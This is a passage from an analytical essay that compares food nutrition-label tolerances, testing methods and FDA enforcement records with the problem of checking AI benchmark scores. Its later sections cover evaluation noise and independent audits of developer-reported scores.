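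Canada rejected a single composite of twelve packages because it cannot show variation within the lot, but kept the twelve-package sample to stay compatible with the United States. The composite of six, which the U.S. Department of Agriculture uses for meat and poultry, carried higher risks. Five separate analyses cost the most and did not fit the twelve-package sample. During the consultation, one respondent proposed two composites of six as a cheaper compromise. The agency agreed about the cost but found that this option increased both risks.

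The agency's headline figures depend heavily on how wrong the label is, because the test reliably catches large errors but often misses small ones. A lot at 75% of its declared value is also below the floor, but it passes 12.5% to 30% of checks. A lot at 60% passes fewer than 1%.

The figures also depend on the 3% allowance for differences between laboratories and lots, an assumption the agency calls historically accepted. If the allowance were 7%, a lot at 70% would pass 4.8% to 15.5% of checks, and a correct label would fail 1% to 7.8% of them.

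Rounding makes an even bigger difference. For the Canadian granola that declared 4 g of fibre, the minimum after the rounding adjustment was 2.7 g, or 67.5% of the declared value. By the same formula, a lot containing 70% of the declared fibre would pass roughly 60% to 73% of the time. The published consumer's risk of 1% to 13% therefore holds only where rounding is small compared with the declared amount.

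Regulators allow no shortfall in added vitamins and minerals, so, ignoring rounding, a lot that contains exactly the declared amount would fail half of its checks. With 10% variation between packages, a lot that contains 110% of the declared amount fails 5.9% of the time, and one that contains 120% fails 0.2% of the time. Manufacturers who want to pass reliably have to add more than they declare.

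### What makes two laboratories comparable

The risk calculation treats differences between laboratories as small. That is reasonable only if the laboratories follow the same procedure and can show that they follow it correctly.

The procedures mostly come from AOAC International, an association of analytical chemists. AOAC has been validating methods for nutrition analysis for over 100 years, according to a paper published by the FAO, the United Nations food agency. A method usually becomes official through a collaborative study, in which several laboratories analyse the same materials using the same written instructions. Chemists distinguish two kinds of spread in the results. Repeatability is the spread when one operator repeats the test in one laboratory with the same equipment. Reproducibility is the spread between laboratories with different operators and equipment, and it matters more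 when a producer and an inspector compare figures.

Official methods are very specific. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a group of chemists in 1992 replaced the buffer, the solution that keeps the acidity steady, in an existing test for fibre. The result became a separate official method, numbered 991.43. A later method, AOAC's *Insoluble, Soluble, and Total Dietary Fiber in Foods* (2011), includes the results of the interlaboratory study behind it, which show how closely the laboratories agreed.

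A laboratory can get wrong results from a good method by using it carelessly. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency recommends that producers use laboratories accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Accreditation covers only named methods, so a laboratory accredited for fat may not be accredited for vitamin D. The agency also advises laboratories to join proficiency tests for each accredited method, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results. None of this is compulsory for producers, who may also use their own laboratories with validated methods.

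Laboratories can also test themselves on food whose contents are already known. *How Do You Know Your Food's Nutrition Facts Label Is Accurate?* describes the reference foods sold by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement institute. They range from peanut butter to fish oil, and each comes with a certificate of the amounts it contains. There is no reference spaghetti sauce, so a company that makes the sauce can use the reference food with the most similar proportions of fat, protein and carbohydrate, which is an infant formula. The proportions should be similar because the rest of a food can interfere with the measurement of one nutrient in it.

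To check its sodium test, the company runs it on the formula and compares the result with the certificate. If the result falls within the certified range, the company can trust the test on its sauce. If not, it has to find the fault before it prints a label.

The certified amounts have errors too. NIST puts its own error at 2% to 5% for minerals, fat, protein and carbohydrate. Vitamins are harder to measure, with errors of 5% to 10% for those that dissolve in water, such as vitamin C, and 10% to 15% for those that dissolve in fat, such as vitamin D. An error of 15% would use up most of a 20% tolerance. In Canada and the United States, producers who add vitamin D don't have that tolerance, so they depend on rounding, overfilling or the regulator's allowance for laboratory error.

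### Dietary fibre and the choice of method

Every sound method should find the same amount of iron in a food sample because iron is an element. Dietary fibre is instead a method-defined quantity, so its value depends on the procedure used to measure it, much as a model's score depends on the evaluation harness.

EU law defines fibre as carbohydrate chains of at least three sugar units that the human small intestine neither digests nor absorbs. If a manufacturer has extracted the chains from a raw material or synthesised them, accepted scientific evidence must also show that they benefit the body. Laboratories cannot observe digestion in the intestine directly, so chemists imitate it with enzymes and count what remains as fibre.

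The measured amount of fibre depends on how the chemist collects it. In older official methods such as 991.43, the chemist adds alcohol to make the long chains settle out, then weighs the solid. Short chains of three to nine units stay dissolved, so they are not counted. These methods also measure several other kinds of fibre poorly, including inulin and the starch that resists digestion. Newer methods, such as 2009.01 and 2011.25, add liquid chromatography, a technique for separating dissolved substances, to measure the short chains as well.

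The European Commission's *Guidance Document for Competent Authorities for the Control of Compliance* (2012), a companion to its guide on tolerances, states that no single method covers the whole legal definition of fibre. Of the 17 methods it lists, eight are general, and only two of those include the short chains. Six others measure one component each, such as the beta-glucan found in oats. An analyst who adds their results to those of a general method may count some fibre twice. The remaining three have not been through AOAC's interlaboratory evaluation. Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, classes all eight general methods as Type I, its category for methods that define the value they measure, even though the eight do not all measure the same thing.

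Some differences between methods are large enough to matter on a label. Ferjančič, Skrt and colleagues (2022) measured 45 foods commonly eaten in Slovenia with both 991.43 and 2011.25. For most of them, the newer method gave significantly higher fibre values.

A new label can contain results from an older method if its values come from a reference table. According to *Implications of two different methods for analyzing total dietary fiber in foods*, the US Department of Agriculture had used method 991.43 for the fibre values in its food databases since 1989. Results from the newer methods were scarce and expensive to obtain. A producer who calculates fibre from such a table may therefore declare less than an inspector using a newer method would find, even if the recipe and the arithmetic are right.

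A newer method can also mismeasure the fibre it is designed to count. Eurofins, a commercial laboratory group, found in *Dietary fibre analysis* that the enzymes in 2009.01 and 2011.25 left some digestible starch fragments in bread and pasta, which the methods then counted as fibre. The error was 0.5% to 1.5% of the food. In the EU, a food needs 3 g of fibre per 100 g to be labelled a "source of fibre", so a bread with 2 g could have appeared to qualify. Eurofins sells fibre tests and had developed a correction, but two other groups confirmed the finding, and AOAC revised both methods in December 2013. Eurofins' *Fiber Testing Evolved* reports that AOAC and the Codex committee on methods now intend to replace both with updated versions.

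Suppose a cereal bar contains 3 g of long-chain fibre and 3 g of short-chain fibre per 100 g, and its label correctly declares 6 g. The EU tolerance allows 4 to 8 g. The bar will fail if the inspector uses method 991.43, which will find about 3 g, but pass if the method also measures the short chains. The European Commission therefore asks inspectors who get a low result from an older method to consider whether it missed part of the fibre.

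A lawmaker can avoid this dispute by naming the method. An old user guide from ANZFA, then the food authority of Australia and New Zealand, records that the two countries' food code included the method for dietary fibre in its clause on nutrition information. The American rule is looser. Unless the regulation specifies a method for the nutrient, the laboratory must use an appropriate AOAC method, or another reliable one if AOAC has none that fits. This excludes home-made procedures in most cases, but AOAC has several official methods for fibre. The European guidance has no formal legal status and leaves it to national authorities to ensure that declared values fit the definition. In the UK, *GC and IFST publish Information Statement on dietary fibre*, from the Government Chemist and a professional body for food scientists, describes three basic approaches, one of which is AOAC's methods.

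A regulator can publish the methods it uses without requiring others to use them. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency lists its method for each nutrient, and for fibre this is AOAC 2017.16. Other laboratories may use different methods, but a company that uses the agency's method can expect to measure the same thing as the inspector. Publishing the choice does not make AOAC 2017.16 a more accurate measure of fibre than the alternatives.

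### Records in place of a laboratory test

American labels must state added sugars separately from total sugars. A sweetened fruit yoghurt contains sugar from the milk and fruit as well as added sugar. Chromatography can measure how much glucose or sucrose is in the yoghurt, but not how much of the sucrose was added, because sucrose from a strawberry is the same molecule as sucrose from a bag of sugar.

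Under the eCFR, the laboratory limit applies to added sugars only if the food contains no other sugars. A fizzy drink whose only sugars are added can therefore fail a laboratory test for added sugars. Yoghurt also contains natural milk sugar, so its maker has to keep written records of how much sugar it added, such as recipes or batch records. The regulation does not give a reason, but it is probably that laboratory tests can't reliably distinguish added sugar from natural sugar.

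Added sugar is harder to determine in fermented foods because yeast and bacteria consume part of it. A company that makes bread or beer has three options. It can keep scientific data showing how much added sugar remains, with a written explanation of why the data are sufficient. It can record the amount added before and during processing, and declare no more added sugar than the total sugar in the finished food. Or it can petition the FDA for another way to comply, if it can show that the reduction is significant and explain why it cannot estimate the remaining amount.

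The same duty to keep records covers some mixtures whose forms count differently on the label. One unit of folate, a B vitamin, is 1 microgram of the natural form or 0.6 micrograms of the synthetic form, folic acid. If a cereal contains 160 micrograms of the two together, the correct label value could be anywhere from 160 to 267 units, depending on the mix, so a laboratory total alone is not enough to check the label. The duty also covers mixtures of natural and synthetic vitamin E, and foods that combine fibre with added indigestible carbohydrates that do not meet the legal definition of fibre.

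Companies must keep these records for at least two years after the food enters interstate commerce, and must show them to the FDA on request during an inspection. If a company fails to create the records or provide them, the food counts as misbranded, just as if a laboratory had found the label false. Without this penalty, a company with a wrong figure would be better off discarding its records. Records are still weaker evidence than a laboratory analysis, because the producer writes them and an inspector who tests the yoghurt can establish only that the added sugars do not exceed the total sugars.

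The FDA can also accept data about a whole type of food in place of tests on a particular lot. A trade association might compile a database for a raw fruit, following the agency's procedures for sampling and analysis. If the FDA approves the database in writing, producers can comply by using the database's values, as long as they handle the food properly. The agency grants approval where there is a clear need, such as for raw produce and seafood. Approval lasts for a limited period, such as ten years, and producers can apply to renew it if farming or industry practice has not changed significantly.

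### When the producer disputes the result

In the EU, Regulation 2017/625 on official controls gives a business that believes the official laboratory made a mistake the right to a second expert opinion at its own expense. The business can ask another recognised expert to review the documents on the sampling and analysis. Where relevant and technically feasible, the authority must also take enough of the food for a second analysis. If the dispute continues, a member state may let the business pay for another official laboratory to review the first result and, where appropriate, repeat the test. The authority can still act at once against a dangerous food.

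In England, the officer normally divides the sample into three parts so that it can be retested if there is a dispute. One part goes to the public analyst, the official food chemist who works for the local authority, one goes to the business, and the officer keeps the third. If the case is heading for court, the prosecution, the business or the court can have the third part sent to the Government Chemist, who acts as the referee analyst and examines it independently.

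Since all three parts come from the same sample, variation between packages should explain little of any disagreement. The referee can concentrate on the laboratory work, including whether the analysts used a suitable method. But if the officer chose the packages badly, all three parts share the fault, and even a perfect analysis of the third part will not reveal it. The only evidence then is the documents on how the officer took the sample.

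## How accurate food labels proved and how often they are checked

The US FDA tested randomly chosen products in 1994 and 1996 to find out how often their labels were accurate. Its later tests mostly covered products that an inspector already suspected, and the results of the two kinds of test are easy to confuse.

### The surveys of 1994 and 1996

Nutrition labels became mandatory on most American packaged food in 1994. That year the FDA took 300 products at random from grocery shelves and compared their contents with their labels. About 87% of the nutrient values were accurate, according to Deseret News' *Most Food Labels Are Accurate* (1994). "Accurate" meant within the legal limits, so a fat value counted as accurate if the food contained at most 20% more fat than the label stated.

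In 1996, the FDA ran more than 2,000 laboratory tests on another 300 products. *Nutrition Facts Labels Getting It Right* (1996), an announcement by the FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), reported that accuracy had risen to 91%. The table combines these announcements with two other sources. The figures for vitamin C and the 1994 figures for vitamin A and iron come from *Food Labeling* (2008), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The 1996 figure for iron comes from *Can Shoppers Judge a Snack by Its Label?* in The Christian Science Monitor.

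| Nutrient | Accurate in 1994 | Accurate in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Total carbohydrate | – | 98% |
| Total fat | 94% | 96% |
| Sugars | – | 95% |
| Calories | 93% | 93% |
| Saturated fat | – | 93% |
| Sodium | – | nearly 90% or nearly 95% |
| Vitamin C | 52% | 88% |
| Calcium | – | 80% or 88% |
| Cholesterol | – | 80% |
| Dietary fibre | – | 80% |
| Iron | 68% | 69% |
| Vitamin A | 52% | 54% |
| All values tested | 87% | 91% |

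The calcium and sodium cells each contain two figures because the official copies of the 1996 press release disagree. The copy on the FDA's website (HHS, 1996) gives the lower figures, and the department's own copy gives the higher ones. Both have the same date and almost the same wording, and neither explains the difference, so it is unclear which is right. With either figure, calcium did worse than fat and much better than vitamin A.

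Two thousand tests on 300 products is about seven per product, or half of the 14 nutrients that a label had to list at the time. The 91% is therefore a share of nutrient values, and the share of products with no errors must have been lower. If each value independently had a 91% chance of being right, only about half of the products would have had all seven right. But errors probably cluster in certain products, which would raise that share.

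The improvement from 87% to 91% may also be due to chance. Values from the same product tend to be right or wrong together, because one mistake about the serving size affects them all. If they were always right or wrong together, each survey would amount to only 300 independent results, and a four-point difference could easily be chance. If each survey had instead consisted of 2,000 independent tests, the difference would be far too large for chance.

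The sample was also limited. The Monitor described the 1996 products as 300 of Americans' favourite foods, such as Del Monte fruit cocktail and Wonder hamburger buns. Bonnie Liebman of the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, accepted the 1994 results for brand-name products but said shoppers still couldn't trust claims on food from local bakeries and delis. Packaging World's *Food label info accurate, says FDA* reported one of her examples, a New York bakery whose "fat-free" muffins contained 10 to 20 g of fat.

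HHS said that most of the errors in 1996 were small, but a few were not. The Klondike ice cream bar's label listed 290 calories and 20 g of fat, whereas the FDA found 550 calories and 30 g. The manufacturer blamed a different interpretation of the serving weight. That can't be the whole explanation, because a larger serving would have increased calories and fat by the same proportion, and the FDA's figures were 90% higher for calories but only 50% higher for fat.

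### Why vitamins and iron did worse

HHS attributed the low figure for vitamin A partly to the difficulty of developing a standard method for measuring it. That is plausible, since even NIST's certified values for fat-soluble vitamins such as vitamin A have errors of 10% to 15%. The Monitor reported that the FDA gave the same explanation for iron, but it is less convincing there because iron, unlike fibre, is not defined by the method used to measure it.

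The legal limits probably also contributed, because fat and calories can exceed the label by 20%, while added vitamins and minerals cannot fall below it at all. Some of the vitamin failures may therefore have been shortfalls small enough to pass if vitamins had the same 20% tolerance.

The failure rate for vitamin C fell from 48% to 12% in two years. That drop is too large to be chance, even if each survey tested only 50 products for vitamin C. GAO does not explain the improvement. Manufacturers may have started adding more vitamin C to allow for losses in storage, or the second sample may have contained foods that were easier to label correctly.

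Total carbohydrate scored highest, at 98%, but for most foods it has only a lower limit, so an excess doesn't count as a failure. The Monitor's list of discrepancies included a meatless burger with twice its declared 5 g of carbohydrate, which a lower limit allows.

### Tests of suspect products

In its 2008 review, GAO found that the FDA had done no random testing of nutrition labels since the 1990s. FDA officials cited limited resources and other priorities, and had no plans for another survey. The agency still tested some products in the laboratory, but investigators often chose them because of an obvious problem, such as a chocolate bar label that listed no fat or sugar.

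| Fiscal year | Domestic products tested | In violation | Imported products tested | In violation | All products in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 106 | 15 | 150 | 36 | 20% |
| 2001 | 93 | 24 | 53 | 20 | 30% |
| 2002 | 85 | 12 | 88 | 23 | 20% |
| 2003 | 147 | 34 | 188 | 60 | 28% |
| 2004 | 181 | 43 | 131 | 38 | 26% |
| 2005 | 141 | 27 | 77 | 19 | 21% |
| 2006 | 115 | 23 | 96 | 27 | 24% |
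| Total | 868 | 178 | 783 | 223 | 24% |

The table ends in 2006 because the FDA couldn't supply the results for 2007. An official told GAO that the person who analysed those data had retired.

Investigators looked for bad labels, so their 24% failure rate depends on how well they guessed. It does not show that a quarter of American labels were inaccurate, or that labels had become worse since 1996. The rise from 20% to 30% between 2000 and 2001 could mean that labels got worse, or that investigators chose more carefully. The 24% is also a share of products, while the 9% of failures in 1996 is a share of nutrient values, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

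Targeted testing is better than random sampling at finding bad labels. If 1% of all labels were badly wrong, a random sample of 300 products would include about three of them, whereas an investigator who follows up complaints and odd-looking labels could find many more with the same laboratory budget. In the targeted tests, four of ten infant formulas lacked nutrients that the law requires. That result justifies urgent action on those four products, but it doesn't show that 40% of all infant formulas were deficient.

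When the FDA tests a product, it chooses packages from a lot at random, so the result is representative of that lot. But the lot may not be typical of food in general. To estimate how accurate labels are overall, the agency would also have to choose the products at random.

The FDA also sampled imported products unevenly. Over the seven years it tested 200 products from Mexico and found 87 in violation. It tested 31 from Italy and only two from Indonesia, although Italy and Indonesia each sold the United States $2.8 billion of farm products and seafood in 2006. Both Indonesian products passed, but a sample of two is almost no evidence about the rest.

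There is no clear sign that the FDA has resumed random testing since 2008. *FDA Issues Updates to Food Labeling Requirements Compliance Program* (Food Safety Magazine, June 2025) reported that the agency had replaced its 2010 programme for checking labels. The new version covers the analysis of samples, but the FDA describes it as guidelines for inspectors who visit food facilities, which is different from a survey of products in shops. The agency also has a long-running survey of packaged foods, whose 13th round took place in 2006 and 2007. According to IFT's *Tracking Label Claims*, the FDA uses it to monitor how companies respond to labelling rules, for example how many products list trans fat or make health claims. Such a survey can show that a label lists 2 g of fat, but not whether the food contains that much.

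### How few labels reach a laboratory

GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* examined the system in 1994, when the new labels were a few months old. It reported about 500,000 nutrition labels on the American market, split almost evenly between the FDA and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, which handles meat and poultry. Together, the two agencies expected to test about 500 a year, or one in a thousand. The FDA planned to test up to 415 foods, but it had often missed such targets because infant formula and medical foods took priority in its laboratories.

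The later figures confirm those doubts. Between 2000 and 2006, the FDA tested an average of 236 products a year. If it was still responsible for about 250,000 labels, as in 1994, it would have tested a label that aroused no suspicion less than once in a thousand years, on average. Officials had told GAO in 1994 that the tests were still useful because they showed the industry that the agency was present.

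Inspectors look at many more labels than they test. The FDA planned to review about 20,000 in fiscal year 1995, and the Department of Agriculture about 100,000. But a visual review can find only missing information and contradictions, such as a "fat-free" claim on a food that declares 1 g of fat. The Department of Agriculture also approved meat and poultry labels in advance, but nobody at its headquarters verified the figures on them. Before 1993, the department required companies to submit laboratory results when they applied for approval of a nutrition label, and periodically afterward. It dropped this rule when nutrition labels became compulsory, because many more products then needed them.

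In 1994, FDA inspectors could ask a company how it had arrived at its label figures, but the company could refuse, and an official told GAO that companies frequently did. Companies must now keep records on added sugars and a few other nutrients, which partly solves this problem, but inspectors still depend mainly on tests to check fat or sodium.

The difference between examining a label and testing the food caused a dispute in 2006. FDA's *Report to Congress on Compliance with Food Label Regulations* (2006) reported about 28,000 field examinations of labels in 14 months. CSPI replied that inspectors had only checked whether a nutrition panel was present, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *FDA Misleads Congress on Agency Efforts to Halt Deceptive Food Labeling*. FDA had also collected 543 samples "for nutrient analysis and/or label review". GAO's table has only 218 laboratory samples for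 fiscal year 2005, which covers most of the same period, so many of the 543 probably never had a nutrient test.

GAO recommended in 1994 that the FDA and the Department of Agriculture jointly assess the accuracy of all food labels. In February 1996, the Department of Agriculture hired a contractor to analyse 300 products with the FDA's survey method. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented, although it noted that the agencies had no plan to coordinate their work.

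### The charge of rules without enforcement

Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling considers American food labelling much weaker than its detailed rules suggest. *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law* (Heinzerling, 2014) argues that a lack of resources has badly weakened enforcement, that responsibility is split between agencies with different aims, and that food producers have too much influence on the rules. In a later, longer article, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law*, she objects that the Department of Agriculture has apparently given up random sampling and that the FDA encourages consumers to trust food companies.

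One of her examples is an FDA rule that lets a label state zero trans fat when a serving contains less than 0.5 g, because smaller amounts are hard to detect. Someone who eats three servings with 0.4 g each takes in 1.2 g from a food labeled as having none. More laboratory tests wouldn't change the label, because it complies with the law.

Shen and colleagues use Heinzerling's work to warn against copying food labels in AI policy. They cite her as reporting that 48% of products in the 1994 random sample misrepresented their vitamin A and C content, and that the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Both figures almost certainly come from GAO's 2008 review, which contains the same numbers.

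GAO reported separate 1994 failure rates for vitamin A and vitamin C, which both happened to be 48%. Combining them could suggest that the same products failed on both. If the laboratory tested every product for both vitamins, the share with at least one wrong value could be anywhere from 48% to 96%. More importantly, the 48% figure is a poor summary of American labels overall, though it is a fair warning about vitamins in 1994. The two vitamin results were among the worst in a survey where 87% of all values and 94% of fat values were accurate, and by 1996 only 12% of samples failed on vitamin C.

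The count of two injunctions covers fiscal years 1998 to 2007. The 2003 injunction was against Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, a supplement maker that had allegedly made drug claims on its labels. The 2006 injunction was against Natural Ovens Bakery, which had a 20-year history of breaking FDA rules, according to FDA documents, and had received a warning letter three years earlier. It is probably the unnamed bakery that the FDA told Congress had a history of false nutrition information. So at most one of the two injunctions seems to have been about wrong nutrient values, which is even less enforcement than Shen and colleagues suggest.

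But injunctions are a last resort. Over the same ten years, courts also seized 21 products for labelling violations. From 2002 to 2007, the FDA sent 463 warning letters that mentioned food labelling and refused entry to 15,226 imported product lines with labelling violations. But few of these actions were prompted by a false number. About half of the warning letters concerned dietary supplements, and the most common labelling fault among the refused imports was missing required nutrition information. The FDA also told Congress about 291 recalls over labelling in 14 months. One was for a "sugar free" bakery product made with sugar, and all the others were for ingredients missing from the list, often allergens.

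The FDA's priorities are defensible, since undeclared peanuts are much more likely to kill someone than a shortfall of vitamin A in a breakfast cereal. The FDA told GAO that most misleading labels do not pose a high risk to public health. GAO replied that the FDA had little basis for saying so, because the agency had not researched which labels were misleading.

### Why most figures were right anyway

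If enforcement is so weak, something else must explain why fat and calorie values were accurate. *Comparison of Label and Laboratory Sodium Values in Popular Sodium-Contributing Foods*, a later study with US government funding, also found that most of the label and laboratory values it compared agreed, and that labels seldom understated sodium. Yet companies had a commercial reason to understate fat and salt, and faced very little chance of a laboratory test.

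Ease of compliance probably explains much of the labels' accuracy. A manufacturer knows its recipe and can calculate fat and calories from standard tables, with a 20% margin for mistakes. Vitamin A is harder to measure and breaks down in storage, and the rules allow no margin when the manufacturer adds it. The same companies, under the same agency, labeled fat accurately and vitamin A inaccurately, often on the same products. Fear of inspection can't easily explain that difference, because inspectors were no more likely to test for fat than for vitamin A.

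This limits what AI developers could learn from the food record. A benchmark score depends heavily on the test conditions, so in that respect it is more like vitamin A than fat. Light enforcement may be enough for a figure that is easy to get right, but the surveys give no reason to think it is enough for one that is hard to measure. They also can't show how accurate labels would be without any enforcement, because the FDA was lightly enforcing the new rules during both surveys.

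Competitors may also help keep labels accurate. A company can have a rival's product tested in a laboratory, and a federal law, the Lanham Act, lets companies sue over deceptive claims that harm their business. POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola under it over a drink marketed as containing pomegranate juice, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims. That case was about an ingredient rather than a nutrition figure, however, and a company whose own figures are doubtful has a reason not to start such a dispute. Large retailers could also demand test results from their suppliers, but the FDA's surveys did not measure the effect of competitors or retailers.

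Consumers have fewer options because federal law gives them no right to sue over a false label. They can sue under state laws such as California's Unfair Competition Law, but Shen and colleagues consider these suits expensive and say they have a limited overall effect on how reliable claims are. Heinzerling wants Congress to let citizens sue under the federal food laws, so that enforcement depends less on the agencies' budgets. She also advises shoppers to read a food label as they would a contract drafted by a stranger.

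## What tolerance a benchmark score could carry

Canada chose a 20% tolerance partly because correctly labelled foods would too often fail a stricter one. A tolerance for benchmark scores should likewise start from how far an honestly reported score can differ from a checker's result. Even if a developer and a checker test the same version of a model with the same harness, prompts, reasoning effort and grading, their scores will differ a little. Changes to the setup can move a score much further, but they are a separate problem.

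### Noise from the questions and noise between runs

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score that an unlimited test would give. For questions with right or wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The science test GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions, so for a model that scores 90% the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or 4.2 points here. One question is worth 0.5 points, which is the difference between the scores OpenAI printed for Claude Opus 5 in its English and Dutch announcements.

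The formula combines two kinds of noise. The 198 questions are a sample of all the questions someone could have written, and another set of equal quality might suit the model better or worse. The model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that the variances from these two sources add up to the total variance. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. A third of the variance then comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from differences between runs.

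If the developer and the checker use the same 198 questions, the first kind of noise cancels, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores equally. Differences between packages mostly cancel in the same way when a referee analyst retests part of a food sample. What remains is the noise between runs:

variance of the difference = R²/a + R²/b

R is the standard deviation of the score from a single run, a is the number of runs behind the developer's figure, and b is the number behind the checker's. More runs by either party reduce the noise. If the checker writes new questions instead, the choice of questions adds noise again, and more runs cannot remove it.

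*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, warns that the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Read literally, "90% on GPQA Diamond" describes performance on 198 questions. A customer who takes it to mean that the model is good at science is reading it as generalized accuracy.

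*VeRA* (2026) gives some idea of how much new questions change scores. It reports tests of 16 models on GPQA Diamond and on 871 variants of its questions, with five runs each. The average score was 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. Fourteen models' scores changed by less than 2 points, but one gained 3.5 and another lost 2.3. Completely new questions would probably change scores more than variants do.

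### How large the noise between runs is

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, without changing anything between runs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, depending on the model and harness, and the gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two honestly reported scores from single runs could differ by up to 4.2 points before the difference became statistically significant. If each score were the average of ten runs, that threshold would fall to 1.3 points.

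Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero doesn't eliminate this noise. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests still cause small differences that grow. In one of the study's examples, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They looked in different places, and only one solved the problem. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test.

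Those agents used fairly small open models. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark on counting in images, includes newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Three repeats of every model and condition gave a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points, so two single runs had to differ by about 1.9 points to count as different. Astra varied least and Kimi K3 most. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, found more noise on GPQA Diamond, a smaller benchmark. Average scores for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and the spread was similar when Epoch changed nothing.

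All these figures assume that the questions are independent. The reading test DROP asks many questions about each of 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller calculated that DROP's true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Such underestimates seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

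### Epoch's check of developers' scores

Epoch AI has compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own. It chose the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. The developers' figures came mostly from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. It would have called a difference significant if the ratio was above 1.96 or below −1.96. The last column of the table adds a stricter calculation, the largest overstatement that Epoch's result can't rule out with 95% confidence. This is the difference plus 1.645 standard errors.

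| Model | Stated score | Epoch's score | Standard error | Difference | Largest overstatement not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 7.4 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 5.9 |
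| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Large (third party's figure) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 1.7 |

None of the differences was close to significant. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores closely match its own and that systematic overestimation seems rare.

The test was too weak to support much of that conclusion. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, it would detect an overstatement four times out of five only if the overstatement was at least 5.6 to 9 points, depending on the standard error. Few developers would dare exaggerate that much on a test anyone can repeat. The last column shows that Epoch's data place only three of the seven self-reported scores within 5 points of the truth.

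The seven scores are more informative together. Six of them are higher than Epoch's, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time if high and low were equally likely. On average, the seven are 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. Pooling Epoch's errors gives a standard error of 1.0 for that average, so the excess could easily be chance.

Epoch AI's stated errors are too large to use as a tolerance for checking developers' scores, because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions, and the developers used the same questions. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and calculates its errors by Miller's method. For GPT-5, the simple formula gives a total error of 2.6 points for a single run. If all of that error were noise between runs, averaging 16 runs would cut it to 0.64 points or less. Epoch states 2.2, so most of its error must come from the choice of questions.

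The same figures give a rough estimate of the relevant noise, which is the variation between runs. Averaging 16 runs reduced GPT-5's error from 2.6 to 2.2 points, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 1.4 points. The same calculation gives 1.9 for Llama 4 Maverick. If the other models are similar and each developer ran the test once, the standard error of the average difference is between 0.54 and 0.73 points. The excess, 1.14 points before rounding, is then about 1.6 to 2.1 standard errors. That range includes the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance is a much less plausible explanation than Epoch's full errors suggest.

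Selective reporting would also produce a small, consistent excess. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a developer that ran the test three times and published the best result would gain 1.2 points on average. Epoch's comparison can't show whether anyone did this, but it makes a large average overstatement on GPQA Diamond unlikely, because even the top of Epoch's wide error range is about 3 points.

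*Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue's project for the AI safety fellowship programme SPAR, found a bigger gap in a larger comparison. It matched 194 scores reported by developers with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), though some large gaps raised the average. SPAR's *Methodology* shows that the paired scores did not always come from the same test setup, and an audit of the project listed 27 methodological issues. The 5-point average therefore can't be used to estimate the noise in honestly reported scores.

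### Why 20% does not work for scores

If a benchmark score only had to reach 80% of its declared value, as the US requires for naturally occurring vitamins, a model with a declared score of 90% could score 72% and still comply. Its error rate would be 28% instead of 10%, so someone correcting its answers would find nearly three times as many mistakes as the declared score implied.

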